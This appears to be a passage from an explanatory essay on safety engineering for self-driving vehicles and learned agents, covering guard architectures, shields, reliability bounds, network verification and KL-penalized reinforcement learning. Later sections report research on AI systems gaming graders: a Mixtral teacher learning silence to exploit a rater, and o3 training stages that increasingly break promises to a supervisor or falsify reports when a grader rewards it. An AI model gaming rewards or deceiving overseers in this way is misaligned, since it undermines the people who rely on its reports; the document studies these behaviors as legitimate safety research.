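Detection rates would help developers choose between these signals, but the benchmarks score how a car drives, not whether it recognized that a scene was unfamiliar. The closest figures come from Le Large and colleagues, who combined PDM-Closed with a version of FlowDrive and rejected any path forecast to cause a collision. In ordinary scenes, the check rejected PDM-Closed's path in 0.45% of time steps and FlowDrive's in 0.37%. These rates measure how often the check raised an alarm, not how many dangers it missed.

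Over 1,118 scenes, the combined program caused 40 collisions without the check and 16 with it. Le Large and colleagues attributed 12 of the 16 to faults in the benchmark and four to wrong forecasts or noisy data. If the same 12 also occurred without the check, it prevented 24 of the 28 collisions not caused by the benchmark, or about 86%. This result is useful for ordinary traffic, but it measures how well the check predicts collisions, not how well it recognizes unfamiliar situations. On interPlan's construction zones, both programs and their combination each scored about 18.

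Even an accurate signal would produce mostly false alarms if unfamiliar situations are rare. Suppose one junction in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a signal detects 90% of unfamiliar junctions but also goes off at 1% of ordinary ones. Over 10,000 junctions, it would produce an average of about 100 false alarms and 0.9 correct alarms. Fewer than one in a hundred of the vehicle's requests for human help would concern an unfamiliar junction. The developer could make the signal less sensitive, but it would then miss more unfamiliar junctions.

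Using all three signals together would help when they fail for different reasons, but at the closed lane all three can miss the problem at once. The red-light rule applies, the networks agree on waiting, and the worker stands where the model predicted. The vehicle could still detect the problem more simply, by checking whether it has waited through several changes of the light while someone waves at it. RAD similarly uses a lack of progress to decide when to relax its rules. It would be safer for the delivery vehicle to call a person, because if it relaxed its rules here, it might cross on red without having identified what the wave meant.

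## Keeping the methods separate: a guard that checks another component

Because rules, imitation and planning each miss some dangers, engineers often combine them. In one design, a complex component proposes an action and a simpler component, the *guard*, checks it. If the action fails the check, a fallback takes over. The complex component can then be an imitator, a planner or anything else, while the developer bases the safety case on the guard. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) defend this approach in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*. They think developers should aim to use AI safely, and that the field has drifted toward trying to make the AI itself safe.

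### From sorting a list to flying an airliner

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a sorting task. A developer has a fast sorting program that is too complicated to verify, and a slow one, bubble sort, with a proof that it works. The fast program can access the list only through a small verified component, which lets it rearrange items but not add, delete or change them. When the fast program finishes, the verified component checks in one pass that the items are in order. If they aren't, or if the program takes too long, bubble sort sorts the list instead.

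The ban on deleting items matters because an empty list would pass a check for order. With both safeguards, the output is correct whatever the fast program does, and Sha points out that even a person could replace that program. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a similar arrangement for language models that write code. An external verifier tries to prove the code correct, and if it finds a counterexample, the model can use it to try again.

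Controlling a machine is harder, because there is often no way to tell whether a command is the right one. Sha's *Simplex* architecture makes an easier check: whether the system would stay within its stability margin after carrying out the command. Simplex rejects any command that might take the system outside the margin and allows the rest, including some that may be poor choices. Crenshaw (2008), in a doctoral thesis from Sha's university, says the resulting system keeps the safety of one algorithm and gains the features of another.

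The Boeing 777 has two flight controllers that work on this principle. The normal one is sophisticated software written for the 777. The backup uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years when Sha wrote. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions the backup can handle, so that the backup can take over at any time.

### A shield for an agent that is still learning

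A guard is especially useful in reinforcement learning, where an agent might otherwise have to make a dangerous mistake to learn from it. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a guard, which they call a shield, before learning begins. To do so, they need a safety specification and a simplified model of the agent's surroundings.

One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 liters and must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 2 liters a second flow in while the valve is open, and up to 1 liter a second flows out. To limit wear, the valve has to stay in each position for at least three seconds. Opening it can therefore add 6 liters before the agent can close it again, so the shield blocks the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 liters. The tank can lose 3 liters after the valve closes, so when the level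 is low, the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 liters. Within these limits, the agent can learn which water levels use the least energy.

To find the limits, a program treats the problem as a game in which the environment chooses any flow the model allows and the agent chooses the valve position. The program works out all the states from which the agent can keep the tank within its limits forever, whatever flow the environment chooses. The shield then allows an action only if it is certain to lead to another of these states. It can give the agent a list of allowed actions, or let the agent choose and replace any unsafe action.

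Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the agent never violates the specification as long as its environment behaves as the model allows. They also prove that the shield rejects an action only if some environment that fits both the model and everything observed so far could turn that action into a violation.

The shield has to stay on after training. If the agent proposes an unsafe action and receives the reward for the safe action the shield substitutes, it has no reason to stop proposing the unsafe one. Penalizing unsafe proposals discourages them but doesn't guarantee that the final policy will avoid them.

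The shield may also be hard to understand. Rieder, Pranger and colleagues (2025) note in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that automatically computed shields are often about as hard to interpret as learned policies. A reviewer may have to rely on the specification, the model and the proof, as with the ACAS X table.

### When safety rests on the guard alone

One of Sha's examples of a component that nobody can verify is a hospital patient who presses a button for more morphine. The pump has to be safe however often the patient presses it. A developer who wants to treat a driving network like that patient has to establish four conditions:

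- *The guard sees every action.* No command may reach the brakes or steering by another route, and a fault in the driving network must not be able to corrupt the guard.
- *The guard's model is sound.* Any action that is safe according to the model must be safe in the world, as with a conservative model. For example, the strict guarantee that le Court (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, offers on the probability of harm applies only when the developer knows the dynamics that matter for safety.
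- *The guard acts in time.* At 20 km/h, with a response time of half a second and braking of 4 m/s², the delivery vehicle needs about 6.6 m to stop. A guard that detects a worker 5 m ahead is too late if braking is its only fallback.
- *A safe fallback exists.* Every state that the guard lets the vehicle enter must offer at least one safe action. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows how to verify this property for some shields. The delivery vehicle's guard must not let it enter the junction unless it can get all the way across, because stopping halfway isn't safe.

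If all four conditions hold, the developer can retrain the driving network every week without weakening the guarantee. But the guarantee covers only the requirements in the guard's specification. The guard also can't make the vehicle useful, since the vehicle will stay parked if the network proposes only unsafe actions.

### A guard that is probably perfect

Developers can rarely be certain that a guard has no faults. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, calculate how much a guard helps if it is only probably perfect. Their work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power plant with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody expected it to be free of faults. Its target was at most one failure per 1,000 demands (occasions when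 the reactor needs to shut down). The backup is hard-wired and so simple that it might have no design faults.

Multiplying the failure rates of two ordinary systems gives the rate at which both fail together only if their failures are independent, and experiments with separately developed programs have shown that engineers can't assume this. Some demands are harder than others. Suppose one demand in 100 is hard, and each system fails on a tenth of the hard demands and never on the rest. Each system then fails once in 1,000 demands overall, and multiplying the two rates gives one joint failure in a million demands. But even if their failures on hard demands are unrelated, both systems fail on one hard demand in 100, which is one demand in 10,000 overall, or a hundred times the multiplied rate.

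Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by describing the backup differently. Let p_A be the probability that the main system fails on a randomly chosen demand. Let p_B be the probability that the backup is *imperfect*, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The whole system can fail only if the main system fails and the backup is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby make the pessimistic assumption that an imperfect backup fails every time the main system does. The probability that the whole system fails on a demand is then at most

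p_A × p_B.

This multiplication is valid because the backup's design either contains a fault or doesn't, and that doesn't change from one demand to the next. A hard demand makes the main system more likely to fail, but it can't make the backup's design more likely to contain a fault. If p_A is 0.001 and p_B is 0.01, the system's failure probability is at most 0.00001.

The result also reduces the testing needed. By the 3/n rule, a developer needs about 300,000 failure-free demands to show a failure rate of 0.00001 directly with 95% confidence, but only about 3,000 to show a rate of 0.001 for the main system. The developer must also justify 99% confidence that the backup is perfect, using proofs, inspection and the simplicity of the backup's design.

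However, assessors don't know the exact values of p_A and p_B, and a reason to doubt one may also be a reason to doubt the other. If the main system fails a test, assessors may suspect that its developers misunderstood what the plant requires, and the backup's developers may have made the same mistake. Suppose an assessor considers two cases equally likely. If both teams understood the requirements well, p_A is 0.0002 and p_B is 0.002. If both understood them poorly, p_A is 0.0018 and p_B is 0.018. The averages are still 0.001 and 0.01, but the average of the products is about 0.000016, which is 64% higher than the product of the averages. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) address this remaining dependence between beliefs.

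Littlewood and Rushby's own solution is to set aside a probability C that some shared fault, such as a misunderstood requirement, defeats both systems. The bound becomes

C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B.

They suggest 0.00001 for C, in line with the limit that British nuclear guidance recommends for claims about shared faults. This doubles the bound in the example to about 0.00002. C also limits how far better engineering can lower the bound. If the developers reduced both p_A and p_B to 0.0001, their product would be one in 100 million, but the bound would still be just over 0.00001.

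Another method, which Littlewood developed with Andrey Povyakalo, multiplies the two claimed bounds and adds the doubts about them. An assessor who is 95% confident that p_A is below 0.0001, and 90% confident that p_B is too, can be 85% confident that the system fails less than once in 100 million demands. This needs no assumption about how the two beliefs are related, but it leaves a 15% doubt that the assessor has to address elsewhere in the safety case.

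### When one missed object defeats both

A nuclear plant's protection systems can measure different things, such as temperature and pressure, but a car's guard often checks the proposed path against the same world model that the driving software used to choose it. If the perception system misses a pedestrian, the driving software plans a path through the person and the guard allows it. A guard that relied on the same predictions as the software in the 2018 Uber crash would have allowed the fatal path.

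Littlewood and Rushby have a version of their bound for systems that run continuously under a monitor. The rate of dangerous failures is at most

M + F × P,

where M is the rate of failures caused by anything the two components share, F is the rate of the main component's other failures, and P is the probability that the monitor is imperfect. Suppose the driving software makes a dangerous mistake of its own once in 10,000 miles, and shared perception causes one every 100,000 miles. Without a guard, that adds up to 110 dangerous failures per million miles. A guard with a 1% chance of being imperfect reduces the bound to 11. A guard that was certain to be perfect would reduce it only to 10, because it would still miss whatever the perception system missed.

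One remedy is to improve the shared model. Jha and colleagues propose a second process that corrects the model by reasoning about the situation. Suppose a car on a freeway is following a truck with a bicycle painted on its rear doors, and the vision system begins to report a bicycle. The second process can conclude that the object is still a truck, because the model already contained a truck and bicycles aren't allowed on freeways. This would have prevented some of the changes in classification in the Uber case. But people do sometimes ride bicycles where they aren't allowed, so a cautious model would have to allow for a cyclist. The second process also can't correct errors about an object that never enters the model.

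In the nearer term, Bloomfield and Rushby would give guards their own sensors and much simpler models, and limit each guard to a narrow set of conditions. Automatic emergency braking is close to what they have in mind. It needs little more than a radar and some equations for how the car moves, so engineers can provide strong evidence that it prevents, say, forward collisions on highways below 80 mph. It works without identifying objects, so classification errors can't affect it. Other guards would cover other conditions, such as city traffic, and a selector would turn on each guard only in the conditions it was designed for. The selector would probably need machine learning to recognize those conditions, but Bloomfield and Rushby think this task is simple enough for testing to provide adequate evidence.

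### The harm that false alarms do

Emergency braking can be dangerous when there is nothing to avoid. Suppose a car without a guard causes one serious collision per million miles, and a guard prevents nearly all such collisions. If the guard also brakes hard for no reason once every 1,000 miles, and one in 1,000 of those stops leads to a serious rear-end collision, the guard causes about as many serious collisions as it prevents.

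A guard can do harm even when it works as its designers intended. In 1997 the pilots of an American Airlines Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main displays went blank. Littlewood and Rushby explain that a monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, but the monitor triggered a reset that shut off the displays.

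Attempts to prevent false alarms can also disable a guard. In 2005 two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped for lack of fuel, although other tanks held plenty. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam. Two computers managed the fuel, and a fault in the one in charge kept its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers did this to avoid false alarms, because the fuel computers had more sensor data and could determine the level more accurately. Littlewood and Rushby think a monitor that checked how the fuel was distributed among the tanks would have revealed the problem much earlier, with little risk of a false alarm.

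For cars, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest placing another safety system between the driving software and the emergency brake. Suppose the driving software classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. Up close, the emergency system would detect an obstruction and brake hard. The added system, with its own, simpler world model, could act earlier and change lanes in case the object isn't a box. It would use machine learning, so its developer couldn't claim that it is probably perfect. It is meant to reduce how often the car needs the emergency brake, which a developer can measure on the road.

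### What Waymo's and NVIDIA's designs support

At a September 2026 conference hosted by the Japanese trade publications Nikkei xTECH and Nikkei Automotive, a PwC consultant said that combining hand-written safety rules with AI is now the mainstream approach in self-driving development. This comes from a sponsored report on the event, *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (日経ビジネス電子版 Special, 2026).

The claims that such combinations support depend on how the parts fit together, and *SafeDSE* (2026) lists them for several standard arrangements. When one component acts and another checks it, the developer claims that the checker detects implausible outputs and doesn't repeat the first component's design faults. When two components do the same job, a disagreement between them can reveal a fault in either. If one can take over from the other, the developer can claim that the car keeps working after one stops.

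Waymo says its cars have a separate onboard system that checks every path the driving software proposes against physical limits and traffic law, and acts as a backstop if a path would break a limit or risk a collision. The company considers this checker essential because it is hard to understand how a single network that turns images into steering commands makes its decisions. But the checker is also based on AI, and uses reinforcement learning and reasoning techniques inspired by generative AI.

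The design supports the claim that a second system examines every proposed path. If ordinary code enforces the physical limits, engineers might also prove that part correct. Traffic law is harder to handle this way, because a checker that forbade crossing on red would stop the delivery vehicle at the closed lane even when the driving network had interpreted the worker's wave correctly. To allow the exception, the checker has to recognize the worker and the wave, which probably takes a trained network. Nobody could plausibly claim that such a network is perfect, so the two-channel result doesn't apply. Waymo would have to measure how many of the driving software's dangerous paths the checker catches.

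An assessor would also need to know how much perception the two systems share. Waymo's cars carry cameras, lidar and radar, and radar still works in heavy rain or fog that obscures the cameras, so a checker could use different sensors from the system it checks. But different sensors don't help if both systems misinterpret the scene in the same way. For example, a path between cones into a closed lane, like those that seven Waymo cars took in May 2026, may break no physical limit, and a checker that hadn't recognized the construction zone would find nothing illegal in it.

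In NVIDIA's design, a classical system and a reasoning system each propose a path, and an arbitration layer evaluates both and selects one, according to NVIDIA's Matt Cragun in 日経ビジネス電子版 Special. The reasoning system is a version of NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Super model, compressed from 34 billion parameters to about 2 billion to run in a car. It can explain its decisions in words, which may help investigators, but an explanation doesn't show that a path is safe.

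This arrangement supports the claim that the car can avoid one system's mistake if the other proposes a safe path and the arbitration layer selects it. Suppose, as in the example of hard demands, that each system proposes an unsafe path in 1 of every 1,000 situations, and both do so in 1 of every 10,000. Exactly one path is then unsafe in 18 of every 10,000 situations. If the arbitration layer picks the wrong path in 1% of those, the car takes an unsafe path in about 1.2 of every 10,000 situations, roughly an eighth of the rate for either system alone. Even a perfect arbitration layer couldn't reduce the rate below 1 in 10,000 unless it could also reject both paths and use a fallback.

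The developer could make a stronger argument if the classical system were simple enough to verify and always had a safe path. The arbitration layer would then use the reasoning system's path only if it passed a verified check, and otherwise switch to the classical system, as in Sha's Simplex architecture.

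## Merging the methods in training

A guard runs beside the component it checks, so a reviewer can examine the two separately. Developers can also combine methods during training, for example by using a planner to generate examples for a network, or written rules to decide which of its outputs to reward. The finished agent then runs only the network, so evidence about the planner or the rules supports the safety case only as far as the network follows them.

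### A collision-avoidance table copied into networks

ACAS Xu is the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft. It tells an aircraft to turn left or right. Early versions looked up this advice in a precomputed table. The table took up more than 2 gigabytes, which might be too much for certified aircraft hardware, so engineers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce it in less than 3 megabytes.

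Here the network learns by imitating a planner, whose output is stored in a table. The table can supply the right answer for any situation in its range, so training data never run short. But the network can still give a different answer from the table, and because its inputs vary continuously, no number of simulated encounters can rule that out.

*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a program of the same name that searches for any input on which a network violates a stated property. Each network in the paper has 300 units that compute max(0, x), so each unit either passes on its input or outputs zero. Fixing which of the two every unit does reduces the network to linear equations, which a computer can solve quickly. But there are about 10⁹⁰ combinations, so Reluplex first solves the linear equations while some units still break the max(0, x) condition, then repairs those units one at a time. It examines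 a unit's two cases separately only if repeated repairs fail. If it rules out every case without finding a violation, the property holds.

Reluplex proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" (no turn needed) in certain encounters with an aircraft directly ahead. It proved that one network always advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is close and approaching from the left. For 41 of the 45 networks, it proved that "clear of conflict" always gets a good score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Those 41 proofs took about 110 hours of computing, and the checks on the other four networks timed out.

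Reluplex also refuted two properties. In 35 networks, "clear of conflict" could get the worst score even when the other aircraft was distant and slow. Engineers accepted this because the networks have a strong bias toward repeating their previous advice. The other refutation exposed an error in how one network copied the table. With the aircraft far apart vertically and a weak left turn as the previous advice, the network should only have continued the turn or ended it, but Reluplex found an input for which it did neither. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and the engineers planned to retrain the network. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic, so its proofs leave a small possibility of error.

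None of these proofs shows that the aircraft stay apart, because each covers a single piece of advice and ACAS Xu gives new advice every second. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked whole encounters. They made generous assumptions: perfect sensors, an immediate response to all advice, and another aircraft that flies straight at constant speed. They rounded positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks, which left a finite number of cases. Then they worked backward from near midair collisions to see whether any could begin with the aircraft safely out of range.

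Their program usually found such a case in less than a minute. The networks also failed without the rounding. In one encounter, a slow aircraft was already moving out of the path of a faster one behind it, and the networks turned it back into that path. Random testing would probably have missed many of these failures. In encounters where the aircraft were also changing relative altitude, 1.5 million random simulations found a near collision only about 7% of the time.

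Bak and Tran could prove safety only for a smaller operating domain. They showed that the version with rounded inputs never comes too close to another aircraft if the unmanned aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. At 964 feet per second, they found another near collision. They point out that a network with rounded inputs is easier to certify because it behaves like a large lookup table.

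Bak and Tran tested early prototype networks and did not run the original table through the same encounters, so their results don't show how many of the failures came from copying. In one case, the other aircraft came into range too late for a slow aircraft to turn away, and the table might well have failed there too.

The safety condition behind a proof about the table can be used to check the networks, even though the proof itself doesn't apply to them. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) checked networks for vertical collision avoidance against the conditions that Jeannin and colleagues had proved safe for ACAS X. It found a network that, after advising a climb of at least 1,500 feet per minute, unsafely advised an equally fast descent.

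Network size is the main obstacle to using such checks more widely. Nath, Yin and Chou (2025), in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, note that verification tools can handle only a few hundred neurons, while learned motion planners often have millions. They let the large network propose paths and train a small network to follow them. They can then verify the small network together with the robot's movement, and build a library of paths that have passed. This works because it again separates proposing paths from following them. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) states that approximation errors leave a network without any guarantee if it hasn't been checked in this way.

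### Copying a planner that waits until it knows

Sometimes developers copy a planner because the planner itself would be too hard to run in the real world. A planner that reasons about its own uncertainty has to estimate, from raw camera images, how likely every relevant state of the world is. *Deploying Physically and Epistemically Compliant Agents* (Christoffersen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a home robot that must make sure its user doesn't leave without the things they need. The robot has to find the user and ask about their plans before it fetches anything. Reinforcement learning might produce a robot that guesses what the user needs from the weather instead of asking.

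They tested a simpler version of this problem in a simulated scavenger hunt. An agent starts in a random room of a house with three to six rooms and three markers on the floor. It has to find a hint, go to the marker the hint describes and make a guess it can't take back. It fails if it hits a wall, picks the wrong marker or guesses before it has the information.

The planner runs inside the simulator, where it can track every place the hint might still be. The network that copies it receives only two small images and, in one version, a written command. Because such a network tends to continue what it is already doing, training gives extra weight to the moments when the planner changes task. Training also uses the network's own successful runs, provided they aren't much longer than the planner's.

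The copy succeeded in more than 90% of trials, while reinforcement learning succeeded in at most 5% despite having more training. One of the reinforcement learners found the hint nearly every time but never learned to use it. Each method had only one training run, but a difference this large is unlikely to be luck.

The copy did worse in larger houses. In 50 trials at each size, it succeeded 80% of the time with eight rooms, 50% with 12 and 36% with 18. Only the eight-room result matches the paper's summary, which gives a success rate above 75% for houses with more rooms than in training. With deliberately vague commands, the copy succeeded in more than 60% of trials.

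The planner follows its rule about waiting for information in a house of any size, as long as its model is right. For the copy, the developer has only the argument for imitation, q ≤ p + δ, where q and p are the probabilities that the copy and the planner guess early, and δ is the difference between copy and planner. If the planner never guesses early, p is zero and q is at most δ. That difference may be small in familiar houses, but the results suggest it grows in larger ones.

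A success rate also doesn't distinguish harmless failures, such as wandering until time runs out, from early guesses, which the planner's rule forbids. The developer can count early guesses automatically because the rule defines them. Three million simulated runs without an early guess would show, with 95% confidence, a rate of at most one in a million in houses like the simulated ones. Christoffersen and colleagues leave a formal certificate for the copy to future work and suggest combining the planner's guarantees with imitation theory.

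### A penalty for leaving the imitator behind

Language models combine the methods in a different order. *Pretraining* is imitation, in which a network learns to predict text that people wrote. Developers then use written principles and human judgments to shape how it answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model's reward is the score a grader gives its answers. Like planning, reinforcement learning searches for whatever scores well, including answers the grader scores highly by mistake.

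To limit the damage, developers often penalize the model for straying from the *base policy*, the imitator they started with. They train the new policy π to maximize its expected reward minus a multiple of

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(x) ln[π(x)/π₀(x)],

where π₀ is the base policy and the sum covers every possible sequence of actions x. The unit of this measure, the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, is the *nat*. If the base policy does something in one run out of 1,000, a policy that always does it pays at least ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. If the base policy never does it, the penalty is infinite.

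This would be real protection if the base policy were a trusted person. A policy with a total budget of 10 nats could make a behavior certain only if the person already behaved that way in at least one of about every 22,000 runs. Total variation, the measure δ in the argument for imitation, would be a much worse limit, because a policy within δ of the person could still choose the plan with the highest reward with probability δ, even if the person would never choose it.

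In practice, the base policy is only a model of people. Cohen and colleagues show why this matters in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* by analyzing an ideal imitator that considers every computable model of its demonstrators, gives more weight to simpler models and updates the weights by Bayes' rule.

Suppose one of these models describes the delivery vehicle's recorded drivers perfectly. Another is identical until the vehicle meets its first purple traffic cone, after which it does whatever earns the most reward. The recordings contain no purple cones, so both models fit them equally well. The second model is more complicated, so the imitator gives it less weight, but only by a factor of 2^Δ, where Δ is the number of extra bits needed to describe the cone, the reward and the search for high reward.

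When a purple cone does appear, the imitator must therefore give the reward-seeking behavior a probability of at least about 2^−Δ, however cautious the drivers are. A policy trained for reward can switch to that behavior and incur a single penalty of about Δ × ln 2 nats, however long it continues. If Δ were only 20, the imitator would give the switch a probability of about one in a million, and the penalty would be about 14 nats.

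More recordings would help very little. They would include some simple events that had never happened before, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the simplest event that still hasn't happened becomes more complicated extremely slowly. The theorem also doesn't show that the highest reward leads to harm. Cohen and colleagues support that claim with separate arguments that designers' rewards usually leave something out.

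### A teacher who says nothing

No computer can run this ideal imitator, so Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a language model, Mixtral. They trained a copy of Mixtral to play a teacher in a written conversation with a student, played by the original model. The teacher received more reward when a second program rated the student's replies as more positive. The researchers built the teacher so that its total divergence from the original Mixtral could not exceed 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

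With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing either, and the rating program gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. It used most of its budget in the first few turns, because Mixtral itself predicted more silence once a conversation had fallen silent. With 10 nats, the teacher fell silent less consistently.

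A language model comparing transcripts chose the original Mixtral over the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time and over the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a worried student with silence. If they are right, the 10-nat teacher stayed within its budget measured against Mixtral but would exceed it measured against human teachers.

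This is good evidence that a policy can exploit a simple pattern that is rare in people but not improbable under the model trained to imitate them. It doesn't confirm the whole theory. The theorem concerns behavior that is simple because it maximizes reward, and silence is simple for other reasons.

The proposed remedy is to use the cautious imitator that asks for help as the base policy. As long as the true demonstrator is among its candidate models, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator would. A policy within 10 nats of the imitator is then also within 10 nats of the demonstrator, and can't do anything the demonstrator would never do. When the candidates' predictions differ too much, the policy stops and asks a person.

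Nobody has a practical version of this remedy for a large language model. Cohen and colleagues hesitate to use several separately trained models as a substitute where a catastrophe is possible. The remedy would also keep a system from going far beyond what people do, and developers often use reinforcement learning because they want a system to do that.

### Does behavior follow the grader?

A model that does what its developer intends and a model that does whatever the grader rewards behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developer intends. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call the second tendency *reward-seeking* and distinguish it from the first by measuring how much a model's behavior changes when its beliefs about the grader change.

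To teach a model what the grader wants, the researchers trained two copies of it on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. Stating the grader's preferences in a prompt wouldn't be reliable, because the model might recognize a test. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of code and the users prefer another, and in the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. Neither set describes how AI models behave, so the copies can't imitate an example. If each copy then writes in the style that its documents attribute to the grader, the model is following the grader over the users.

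The researchers first tried this method on models they had trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it always correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, it wrongly showed the model trained to please users as leaning slightly toward the grader. The researchers attribute this error to weak training of that model.

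They then applied the method to four stages of a single reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, which had no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model at later stages sided more with the grader against users, leadership and an invented European law. When the grader wasn't one of the two parties, the model's preference between them changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others.

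In another test, which involved honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could complete its task only by breaking the promise. One copy's documents said the grader rewards completing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents said the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task completed.

| Stage of the o3 run | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
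|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so most of the change came from documents that said the grader rewards honesty, which made the model much more honest. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports a similar pattern when models had to choose whether to falsify regulatory reports. It also tested models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to cheat on programming tests. One of them shifted toward the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. A weaker cheater shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 without the training.

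These results limit how far developers can rely on the borrowed-safety argument. A perfect imitator would follow the grader to some extent, because people also behave better when they think someone is checking. But every stage of the o3 run began from the same pretrained imitator, so the increase must have come from later training. A low rate of broken promises among the people who wrote the training text is therefore weak evidence about the model late in training.

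Test records become weaker evidence too. If a model like this kept its promise in 3,000 tests because it expected a grader to reward honesty, it could fail far more often when it expects no grader, or one that rewards only finished work. Training against the bad behavior may not help, because the model could learn when graders reward honesty and remain just as inclined to do whatever they reward.

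Late in training, the model in effect acts on a prediction of what the grader will reward, but that prediction is implicit in its parameters. The model therefore has a planner's tendency to exploit errors in its goal, but a reviewer has no explicit model or goal to inspect. The o3 results come from unfinished models without safety training rather than the product OpenAI released, so they show what reinforcement learning can do to an imitator but don't measure how often released models break promises.

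### Whether an imitator can keep learning

Developers could avoid this problem by training the agent only to imitate people. Byrnes debated that option online with Cole Wyeth, who had proposed a safety plan based on pure imitation. Byrnes objected that people continue to learn for months and years, and that an imitator without this ability would be far less useful. If developers add another way of learning, the system is no longer a pure imitator, and the safety argument for imitation no longer applies. In Byrnes's example, an agent learns Pac-Man from people who are always nice to the ghosts. If it then keeps learning by maximizing its score, it will soon stop being nice to them.

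Wyeth replied that the agent wouldn't need a second objective. Better algorithms might let it imitate people faithfully over much longer periods, including the way they learn.

Byrnes imagined training a network to imitate AlphaZero's improvement at chess, using records of its progress from beginner to grandmaster, with a rating of 2500. Byrnes was confident that the network couldn't then continue to 3500, far above any human player, without further training. Wyeth agreed about today's methods, but thought a future imitator could do it if it had access to the same chess simulator and played about as many games as AlphaZero. Another participant argued that a language model could write out a search through possible moves and learn from the results. Byrnes didn't dispute this, but pointed out that it would be another way of updating the network as it runs, and so would need its own safety argument.

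Wyeth's version would keep the borrowed-safety argument, at least in form. But if the imitator learns for the equivalent of centuries, no person has ever been in its position, so nobody can estimate p from people's track record. Wyeth's idea also depends on algorithms that nobody has yet. Developers who want continued improvement today mostly use reinforcement learning, which is the situation Byrnes describes.

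### Written principles as training material

AI companies also write down how they want their models to behave. Unlike the rules in a rule-based system, this text only guides training, and the trained network produces the behavior.

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, mostly favors judgment over rules. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), it argues that judgment can adapt to new situations and weigh competing considerations, and that rules can produce bad results when followed rigidly. It accepts that judgment comes "at some expense of predictability, transparency, and evaluability". It considers rules better when mistakes would be very costly, when judgment may not be reliable enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would encourage manipulation. The constitution therefore also includes a few *hard constraints*, things Claude should never do. According to The Decoder, Anthropic uses the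 document to create synthetic training data.

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document of about 28,000 words, with rules for handling problems such as conflicting instructions and risky requests. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025), people who compare the model's answers for training use the spec as a guide, and OpenAI also tests models against it. In *deliberative alignment*, OpenAI teaches its reasoning models to recall the text and reason about it before they answer.

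If a developer trained the delivery vehicle with the first approach, its network would learn from many examples of why drivers obey people who direct traffic, and might extend that reason to a farmer moving cattle across the road. With the second, the vehicle might write "a road worker may override the light" before it crosses. An investigator could use either text to learn what the developer wanted and whether the vehicle's action violated it. But no code would make the vehicle follow the text, even for a hard constraint, unless the developer added a separate guard to enforce that constraint.

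Training can also get a model to follow safety rules without making it able to tell whether an answer follows them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification*, trained small open models in a way similar to deliberative alignment, first on examples of safe answers with reasoning and then with reinforcement learning that rewarded safe answers. The models gave fewer harmful answers to prompts designed to trick them. But they didn't reliably get better at judging whether a given answer was safe, even when they were shown the safety rules. One got worse with training, and another stayed close to chance.

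Zhang and colleagues then trained models to judge their own answers first, which also made the answers safer, including against tricks that weren't in the training data. This suggests developers can partly correct the problem. Another AI model supplied the correct verdicts, and the trained models had only 7 to 14 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better.

### How often models break their own principles

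A readable principle lets outsiders search for violations. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* divided Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec into about 200 testable statements each. An AI agent then held conversations designed to make the models violate them, and the researchers checked the suspected violations against the documents.

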